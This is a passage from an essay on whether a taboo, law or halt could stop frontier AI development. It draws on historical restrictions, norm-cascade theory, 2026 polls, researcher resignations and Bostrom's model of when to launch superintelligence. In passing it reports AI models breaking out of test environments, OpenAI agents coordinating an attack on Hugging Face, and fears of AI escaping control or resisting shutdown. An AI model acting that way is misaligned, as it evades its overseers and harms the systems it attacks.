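Research on geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, has continued despite opposition. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* overstates the effect of that opposition when it says it has prevented even research. Scientists continued to study geoengineering with computer models, and in 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to the subject, including small outdoor experiments.

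Harvard's project was easy to stop because the researchers had announced their plans, appointed independent advisers and needed a Swedish partner to launch the balloon. They also had no product to sell. Make Sunsets, which sold "cooling credits", asked far fewer people for permission. An AI company with billions of dollars in revenue at stake would probably resist this kind of opposition much longer than Harvard did.

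### Encryption and the Bernstein case

For much of the Cold War, American law treated encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. This caused little trouble while the main users were armies, spies and banks. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. By the early 1990s, companies needed strong encryption to do business on the internet.

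The government generally let companies export encryption only if it was weak, so foreign customers had little reason to buy it. A typical limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

Many programmers thought the law was foolish and were proud to defy it. Some printed encryption algorithms on T-shirts. Phil Zimmermann wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The government proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption but let the police read messages with legal authorisation. Companies and civil-liberties groups opposed it, and the government dropped it.

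Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he called Snuffle. Officials told him he would need to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government loosened the rules in January 2000. Government restrictions on AI code could face a similar challenge, but the Supreme Court never decided the question, so the outcome is uncertain.

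This case is the best historical support for the premise that law alone cannot stop research. The work was valuable, easy to copy and hard to detect, and the controls failed within about ten years of ordinary people starting to want it. They might have lasted longer if programmers had been ashamed to break them. But the controls also lacked public support, because most people outside the government saw no great danger in private messages. A law that researchers considered sensible might have done better even if they felt no revulsion at the work.

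The government was also trying to stop the spread of something that already existed. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it, because inventors tend to cluster in a few places and need capital and skilled colleagues. This is a reason to think a halt to frontier AI would work better than the encryption controls did. But a halt would not help much with methods that researchers had already published, or with a stolen copy of an AI that could do research.

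### Comparing the cases

The table lists these cases alongside the nuclear and biological ones. The ratings are rough, and "held" means only that the specific restriction was kept, so a treaty can hold even if people find another way to do much the same thing.

| Restricted activity | Taboo | Law or formal rule | Chance of detecting a breach | Payoff from a breach | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
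| Using nuclear weapons in war | Disputed | No general ban on the nuclear powers | Certain | Sometimes high | 81 years |
| Cloning a baby | Yes | In many countries | Moderate | Low | Nearly 30 years |
| Editing a baby's genes | Partial | In many countries, often weak | Low | Moderate | 3 years |
| Making biological weapons | Yes | Treaty without inspectors | Low | Moderate to high | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
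| Creating mirror bacteria | Forming | American funding ban | Low to moderate | Low | 2 years, but nobody can do it yet |
| Publishing fission results, 1939 | No | No | High | High | Under a month |
| Publishing fission results, 1940–45 | No | Voluntary committee | High | Moderate | About 5 years |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | No | No | Moderate | High | 7 months, as planned |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | No | Funding pause | High for funded work | Moderate | 3 years, as planned |
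| Gain-of-function research since 2025 | Partial | Funding ban | High for funded work | Moderate | Under 2 years |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Weak | Treaty | Very high | Low, given underground tests | 63 years among the first three members |
| Making CFCs | No | Treaty | High | Low, given substitutes | 30 years in rich countries |
| Geoengineering experiments outdoors | Partial | Mostly none | High if announced | Low so far | A few years |
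| Exporting strong encryption | No | Yes | Low | High | Decades with little demand, then about 10 years |

The bans on atmospheric nuclear tests and CFCs held without a taboo, so lasting restraint does not always need one. A halt to frontier AI might still need one, because these cases are too unlike AI to settle the question. Other countries could detect breaches of these bans from a distance, and people who complied had another way to get most of what they wanted.

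No restriction in the table lasted for decades where breaches were hard to detect and brought large benefits. The encryption controls failed with only a law behind them, and the ban on biological weapons also failed in the Soviet Union, even though it was backed by both a law and at least an official taboo. AI research on small machines would probably also be hard to detect and bring large benefits. These cases therefore give good reason to doubt that law alone could stop it, but almost no reason to be confident that adding a taboo would be enough.

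These cases give somewhat less support to the surveillance reading. Barnett thinks that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. AI Impacts replies that ordinary institutions have held back several technologies for about fifty years without one. None of the test ban, the ozone treaty and the recombinant DNA guidelines required anyone to watch what individuals read or wrote. But all three dealt with explosions, factories or publicly funded laboratories, rather than a scientist working alone on a computer.

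Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of taboo, law, detectability and payoff. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, more than the number of cases. The cases also aren't independent, since four involve nuclear physics and seven involve biology. Most were included because people concerned about AI or dangerous science remembered them, so the quietly dropped projects that Maas describes are missing.

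This sample is too small to show how much a taboo improves the odds that a restriction will hold. Three of the open-ended restrictions, on using nuclear weapons, cloning babies and making biological weapons, had at least a plausible taboo behind them, and two of them held. Three others, on atmospheric nuclear tests, CFCs and encryption, relied on law with little or no taboo, and two of those also held. If historians changed their minds about whether a single restriction held, the success rate for its group would go from two-thirds to either one-third or 100%.

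## Whether a taboo on AI research could form

The fourth premise, that a taboo can stop AI research, assumes that the people who fund, direct and carry out the research could come to share that taboo. The biologists who gave up working on mirror bacteria had grants and reputations at stake, but no large industry depended on their work. AI has more than a billion users, and investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it. Opinion has also changed a great deal since Colbourn and Miller wrote about a taboo in 2023, so some of what they and their critics expected can now be checked.

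### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. First, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, others join in a cascade, largely because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, where a taboo belongs, people internalise the norm, which means they take it for granted and stop arguing about it.

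Campaigners against landmines went through the first two stages in about five years. They formed an international coalition in 1992, about 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink think the tipping point usually comes when about a third of the world's countries have joined, but it also matters which countries they are. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that felt threatened by Russia decided to leave it. A landmine ban can still save many lives without the great powers, but a halt to frontier AI would stop hardly any of the work if it left out the United States and China.

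It is hard to tell from outside how close a cascade is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person still breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet someone watching the second would see only one person break a window while 99 others stayed peaceful.

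The same reasoning applies to resigning from an AI company. Suppose the average researcher in a laboratory of 100 would quit once 25 colleagues had, and that thresholds follow a bell curve around that average. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, about four people quit. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. The average is the same in both cases, so no one could predict the outcome from a survey of average opinion.

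Real companies can also interfere with a cascade by raising salaries, or by hiring replacements who know why the others left and don't mind. A resignation affects other people's decisions only if they hear about it and understand the reason. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

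### Researchers deciding whether to quit

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not dismiss the safety work as fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

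Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he stayed in his job. In Granovetter's terms, Coxon had a threshold near zero and Hubinger has a much higher one, though they seem to agree about the danger. Stanciuc calls this a trap, because anyone who stops alone leaves frontier AI development to whoever worries least. Someone who reasons this way will watch rival companies as well as colleagues, so a cascade would probably have to reach all the leading laboratories at about the same time.

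Disapproval has so far led some researchers to move from one company to another. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Coxon also left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. As long as one leading company seems respectable, people with a bad conscience can move there and continue frontier development.

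Surveys suggest that before 2026 most AI researchers were far from giving up their work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Yet only about 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and about 38% preferred faster progress. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether to halt research aimed at AGI until there was a way to control it fully. About 70% opposed a halt. These researchers had weighed a serious risk against the benefits and decided to continue, so they had no taboo against the work.

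Some of them have probably changed their minds since. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Thompson observes that most of the signatories then went back to building more powerful AI. The letter may still have been a step towards a norm, because each signatory learned that a thousand others in the field had similar fears, but signing it didn't require them to give anything up.

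### From outrage to a shortage of talent and money

Miller thinks a taboo could form without researchers persuading each other. It would begin with the harm AI does to the public, through lost jobs, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence. Novels and films since *Frankenstein* have already taught people to fear artificial minds, so he thinks real events only have to connect with that fear. He expected unemployed professionals to be especially effective at organising a backlash, because they would have education, political skill and plenty of free time. He guessed that job losses would provoke a backlash within five to twenty years.

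People tend to blame other people rather than abstract forces, so the outrage would fall on AI researchers. Their work would stop being glamorous, and friends, partners and landlords would start to avoid them. Miller expects most to leave then, since they could earn good money in computer games or cybersecurity. AI researchers are used to admiration and haven't had decades to get used to hostility, as scientists who study the genetics of behaviour have.

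Next, funds that avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and the stigma would spread from AI laboratories to the large companies that own them. Some investors would sell because they expected others to. Then cloud providers, banks, lawyers and even caterers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws against AI research would then pass fairly easily, and the police would need less surveillance because neighbours and colleagues would report anyone who broke the law.

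Each step in this sequence depends on the ones before it. If there were five steps and each had a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). The real steps might reinforce each other, which would improve the odds.

The early steps have partly happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. But there is little sign of the later steps. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest such sale ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). At that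 price, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company had shares worth $15 million. Employees still waiting to receive their shares have a strong reason to stay, although those who can already sell can afford to leave.

One early reader of Miller's essay objected that outrage about sex should have got the internet and video games banned by now. Many people are ashamed of online pornography, but they don't shun network engineers. Miller probably underestimates how readily people separate a technology from its worst uses. He may also overestimate how much AI researchers care about the opinion of strangers. In an online discussion in 2025, he urged people to stigmatise AI workers, and an alignment researcher at OpenAI answered that the tactic would not work on people like them. Another participant suggested condemning the work rather than the person, because someone who has been called evil finds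 it harder to change sides.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64% held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast. In another poll that month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

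Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the poll question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But when Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American companies should do, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about a September 2026 poll, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when offered one.

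Even the 30% chose a conditional stop. Gallup asked Americans whether human cloning was morally wrong. A question about the right speed for AI instead assumes that some speed is acceptable, so it cannot reveal much about a taboo. A better test would be to ask whether building superintelligence is morally wrong, and then ask those who say yes whether they would still think so if scientists agreed it was safe.

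### Disliking AI products

Americans have been using AI more while liking it less. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) describes a similar pattern among young adults.

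Much of this dislike is about things that a taboo on frontier development would not affect. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. But Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives self-driving vehicles as an example of AI worth keeping. In *Stop!* (2026), he begs researchers to walk away from general superintelligence and self-improving AI, and to build specialised systems instead. Miller also has no objection to people who work on self-driving cars, and has complained that no good terms distinguish them from people trying to build superintelligence.

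Without such terms, people could easily direct their anger at targets other than AI researchers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (October 2026) reported majorities for both views. A campaign against data centres could slow frontier development by limiting computing power, whatever the campaigners thought of the research. But they might be satisfied if the company built elsewhere or paid for its own power station. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Someone who mainly fears misuse has good reason to want tighter rules for users, but less reason to think the research itself is shameful.

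Dislike of AI products could still help a taboo to form. It makes politicians less afraid to restrict AI companies and exposes researchers to some disapproval from their families. But tobacco suggests that the effect can be limited. Governments and doctors have condemned smoking for about sixty years, and working for a cigarette company is embarrassing in many circles, yet the companies still find scientists, managers and investors.

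### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. This attack on the company looks at first like the beginning of a taboo. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the geneticist George Church, who had earlier signed the warning about mirror life. Miller, Miotti and Soares also signed.

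People who want AI built as fast as possible also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the list includes both Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical and wanted too much power, but they did not share the view that frontier development is wrong. The supporters of open-source AI who signed would presumably like many more people to be able to build powerful models.

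The statement is therefore evidence that stigma can attach to an AI company, but only weak evidence of a taboo on the company's work. An executive who never mentioned the dangers of AI would escape the charge of hypocrisy. Still, if the criticism gains acceptance, conscientious researchers may find it harder to tell themselves that there is one respectable place to do this work. The share sale went ahead the next day, so investors were evidently not deterred.

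### Matthew Barnett's objections

In a 2023 forum discussion of *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a pause supporter predicted that a strong taboo would form once the world accepted that AGI would probably cause extinction, and pointed to the absence of human clones. Matthew Barnett granted that a taboo might halt AI for decades, but gave six reasons to think it improbable.

Barnett's first objection was that several well-funded firms were already trying hard to build AGI, which he doubted had ever been true of cloning. The supporter replied that eugenics had been quite popular in polite society until the Nazis. Eugenics is a fair example of a respectable idea becoming shameful, but it took enormous crimes to discredit it, and Sweden and some American states were still sterilising people without proper consent in the 1970s. Barnett's objection is also stronger now than when he made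 it, because competition in AI has grown fiercer. By March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Law.

He also thought AGI would be much cheaper than cloning, guessing that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training AGI would eventually cost about $1 million. Anyone who had it could then copy it, so one rich person could defeat the taboo by breaking it once. The fall in training costs since then supports him. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its rated speed, a model trained with 10^26 operations costs roughly $110 million. With methods improving sixfold a year, an equally good model would cost less than $1 million within three years. However, that model would only match something like the models of 2026, and a halt would slow the improvement in methods.

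Barnett's third reason was that AGI offers a much larger reward than cloning, and sooner. Miller, answering a similar point elsewhere, called the benefits speculative and argued that people stop believing something is beneficial once they are ashamed of it. Both have turned out to be partly right. Investors expect huge profits, but in September 2026 only 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. A public that expects little from AI could support a taboo, but the people who would have to give up the work expect the most from it.

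Barnett also raised the problem that the same kinds of chips run video games. He thought a taboo would have to extend to many things that people consider harmless. The supporter answered that governments would at first need to restrict only huge concentrations of chips, which would leave ordinary users alone for years while they got used to a limit. This is a good reply for the first ten years or so. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100s, far more than any gamer owns, and people have objected to data centres without objecting to games consoles. The reply gets weaker as algorithms improve and the limit has to come down.

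Barnett doubted that many people felt disgust at GPT-4. The supporter thought they might in a year or two, when AI was controlling robots that could do their jobs. Three years later, robots have not taken over most manual work, and Americans seem to feel worry and anger about AI more than disgust. Anger can sustain a political campaign, but it usually depends on a grievance that somebody could settle, for example by compensating people who lost their jobs. Disgust is much harder to settle this way, which is one reason it protects the norm against cloning babies.

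Finally, Barnett expected that the world would never fully agree on the danger, because the arguments were speculative and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too late. The supporter conceded that this was "a massive problem", and compared it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before many people had died of Covid. Concern is now wider than either of them seems to have expected, with large majorities of Americans and some of the people who run AI companies worried about human survival. But Barnett's point still holds, because people who accept that there is a risk disagree about whether it is 1% or 50%, and whether stopping would reduce it.

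### Whether the norm could cross borders

Miller has argued that the whole world could come to stigmatise reckless AI development, because some moral feelings, such as revulsion at murder, appear in almost every culture. A forum member who wanted to build AI as fast as possible replied that a society less disgusted by AI would grow richer, buy more chips and pull further ahead, until the others had to give up their scruples to keep pace. Miller conceded that this sounded somewhat plausible in the abstract. Murder is a poor comparison, because few countries have thought they would fall behind by punishing murderers. The economic argument is more persuasive, though it assumes that the less scrupulous country can buy the chips and that its AI does not turn on it.

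American voters seem to care less about racing China than their government does. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a highly important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

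The Chinese public likes AI much more than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey summarised in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos reaches mostly educated city-dwellers in China, but the kind of popular backlash Miller describes looks unlikely there for now.

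Chinese officials are a more likely source of a norm. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, mentions the risk that AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

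Party leaders who fear losing control have a sincere reason to want restraint, and researchers who depend on the state for jobs and chips would quickly notice if the official line hardened. Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui as strongly as foreign scientists did, so they can share a professional norm with scientists elsewhere. But *Qiushi* was discussing how to govern AI, and the government still wants China to lead in it. A norm that spreads because officials approve of it could reach what Finnemore and Sikkink call the cascade without anyone internalising it, and may then disappear when officials change their minds.

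### Whether it would take a disaster

Some people expect a taboo only after AI has killed a lot of people. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that governments would restrict AI research after such a disaster, even though they largely shrugged off Covid. It mainly compares an AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did not conclusively kill anyone but led to rules so strict that new American plants became uneconomic. A pandemic usually looks like an act of nature, whereas the public can blame the owner of a reactor or an AI system. If an AI released by Google or Facebook killed large numbers of people, politicians would compete to condemn the company.

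Nuclear power is a useful comparison but a less encouraging precedent than the post implies. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand, and France kept building them throughout the 1980s. Commenters on the post add that the accident didn't stop the production of nuclear weapons, and they suspect that governments would likewise restrict the public's access to AI while their own laboratories carried on. The accident led to regulation, but it didn't make nuclear engineers outcasts. One commenter thinks regulation can even hinder a moral norm, because people stop asking whether something is right once a law permits it.

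It might also be unclear who was to blame. Another commenter imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts think an AI hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or an accident. Investigators take a year to find a convincing answer, and by then the story is no longer news. Miller's mechanism would stall in a case like this, because people wouldn't know whom to be outraged at.

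The break-ins of 2026 were a mild version of the experiment, and nobody disputed who had caused them. OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests and promised better monitoring. The incidents worried people, but *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the surge in public attention to Coxon's resignation in September, with calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives adding to it. A young researcher giving up a good job seems to have moved people more than the hacking did.

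Scientists changed their minds about mirror life after respected insiders did, even though no one had died, so a disaster is probably not strictly necessary for a taboo to form. But the mirror-life researchers had an easier choice, since they were giving up a distant ambition rather than a product that people already paid for. Without a disaster, campaigners would have to persuade AI researchers one by one while companies kept hiring. A disaster might lead to a norm within months, but one big enough to do that might come from an AI system that people could no longer switch off.

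## The harms a taboo could do

People who had just lived through an AI disaster would probably not distinguish carefully between kinds of AI research. They might condemn harmless or useful work, and keep condemning it long after the danger had passed. Some advocates of a halt share this worry, although they usually think building superintelligence soon would be much worse.

### A halt that never ends

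The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In late 2023 he told UnHerd, a British online magazine, that he had begun to worry that AI might become "so stigmatised" that nobody could say anything positive about it, and that the result might be more or less a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and he still wanted people to be slightly more worried about AI than they were. But he thought nobody could stop public concern at the right level, and he compares it to "a big wrecking ball" in a fuller transcript quoted in thezvi's reply, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.

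Bostrom also doubts that a permanent ban would keep people safe, because synthetic biology or nanotechnology might kill everyone instead, and a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent that. Suppose each of the three technologies has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Without AI, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving the other two. If AI comes first and removes the other dangers, humanity's chance of survival is 90%. But if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the ban is much safer, so the argument depends on how dangerous AI is compared with the other technologies.

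MIRI, one of the strongest advocates of a halt, agrees that a permanent one would be terrible. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought humanity would lose nearly all of the future's value if it never built AGI. Bensinger accepts that society might overreact but considers underreaction far more likely. thezvi puts the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1% and 10%, and would still prefer that outcome to the present course.

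Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out what waiting costs the people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then lengthens the average life if:

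(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If AI medicine raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

A second version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if people launched superintelligence today, g the fraction by which safety research cuts that risk each year, and t the number of years they wait. The average person can then expect to live for this many more years:

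E(t) = 40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(1 − g)^t)

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies 1,400 by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Someone who followed the model would then still take about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

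The formula also shows what happens if people wait longer. The table gives the expected remaining years of life if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Risk if launched today | Launch at once | Wait 20 years | Wait 50 years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 | 844 | 429 | 40 |
| 50% | 700 | 813 | 429 | 40 |
| 80% | 280 | 782 | 428 | 40 |

At an initial risk of 50%, a 20-year halt is better than launching at once, but a permanent halt is far worse than either. Suppose a taboo made the 20-year halt possible but might also make it permanent. The taboo would be worth adopting only if the chance of permanence were below about 15%. That threshold rises to about 68% if the initial risk is 80%, and if the initial risk is 20%, the taboo would never be worth adopting. Bostrom and Bensinger may therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about how taboos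 work.

The model counts only people alive now. If future generations matter too, a delay of a few decades would do relatively little harm, but extinction would do far more, and so would never building superintelligence. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

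Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement against the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Worldwide enforcement would increase the risk of permanence, because no country could restart the work alone. People may also keep postponing the launch. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they will always have good personal reasons to wait another decade.

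### Nuclear power

Opponents of a taboo can point to nuclear power, whose bad reputation has outlasted the reasons for it. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Yet Germany quickly closed eight reactors after Fukushima in 2011, and it shut its last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely because dirtier air shortened people's lives.

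Nuclear power faced other obstacles besides stigma. New reactors in Europe and America have often been years late and far over budget. France, meanwhile, kept getting most of its electricity from nuclear power despite the stigma. The stigma has also faded. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, after 22 years, and Gallup found that American support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. A similar stigma on AI might last for decades rather than forever, though in Bostrom's model even the difference between 20 years and 50 is very large.

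Public opinion of nuclear power could recover partly because hundreds of reactors kept running. Belgians could see that the reactors in neighbouring France worked. During a worldwide halt, nobody would be running a superintelligence, so sceptics of the taboo would have no such record to show. This is a reason to expect a taboo on AI to last longer than the one on nuclear power, unless safety research could produce convincing evidence some other way.

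### Making the taboo conditional

Supporters of a halt usually answer that it would end once certain conditions were met, such as the scientific agreement and public support that the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. People could certainly hold a norm that ends on such conditions, but it is doubtful whether they could do so if they saw the research as taboo.

No test will reduce the risk to zero. Somebody would have to decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe was low enough, and that depends on what people would get in return. People with a taboo refuse to weigh such a risk against benefits, and the question might outrage them. They also could not give the public support that the Statement requires, since they would think the project wrong whatever the tests showed.

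It might be possible for most people to treat building superintelligence without permission as unthinkable, while a small official body weighs the evidence and decides when to give permission. Medicine already does something similar. Doctors who skip ethical review may be disgraced, but review committees routinely approve trials and openly weigh the risks against the benefits. This works partly because a trial can start with a few volunteers, so a committee's mistake harms few people, and partly because nobody shuns the committee for approving a trial. After thirty years of an AI taboo, the members of the equivalent body would have grown up with it, and they might lose friends if they approved a project.

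Strong moral objections to a technology sometimes disappear. Many people condemned IVF before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and the sight of a healthy child reassured many of them. She was born because two scientists and a couple went ahead despite the objections. Advocates of an AI taboo want above all to prevent anyone from trying the technology to see what happens.

Advocates therefore have to choose between a norm that can be lifted in response to evidence and a taboo. With the first, companies will also produce evidence, some of it misleading, and press for it to count. A taboo would better withstand that pressure because its supporters would not listen to the companies, but they would not listen to a sound proof of safety either.

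### The cautious leave first

In an email published as Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023), the writer predicts that stigma will discourage thoughtful people from AI research more than it discourages malevolent ones, and so make a bad outcome more likely.

In a hypothetical field of 700 cautious and 300 reckless researchers, stigma that drove out 80% of the cautious and 30% of the reckless would leave 140 cautious researchers and 210 reckless ones. The field would shrink by almost two-thirds and have 90 fewer reckless researchers, but the cautious share would drop from 70% to 40%. If a company picked teams of five at random, the chance that a team had no cautious member would rise from about 0.2% to about 8%.

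Progress would slow much less than the field would shrink. By the AI Futures team's estimate of how research effort depends on headcount, a field that kept 35% of its people would keep nearly 80% of its effort. A taboo this strong would slow research slightly and leave it to noticeably worse people.

Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on what the cautious people were doing. If they notice dangers and persuade their employers to act, their departure could be disastrous. But if Coxon is right that safety work gives way to competitive pressure, careful employees mostly give a company skill and respectability, and it would be better for them to take both elsewhere. Their presence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak up, since people who knew of He Jiankui's plans kept quiet about them.

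The example also leaves out the law. If governments control the chips, 210 reckless researchers may have no hardware to train a model on. Without such control, the proportion of reckless researchers matters a great deal, because the remaining researchers can keep building larger systems with fewer colleagues to object.

### Work that moves, and safety research that stops

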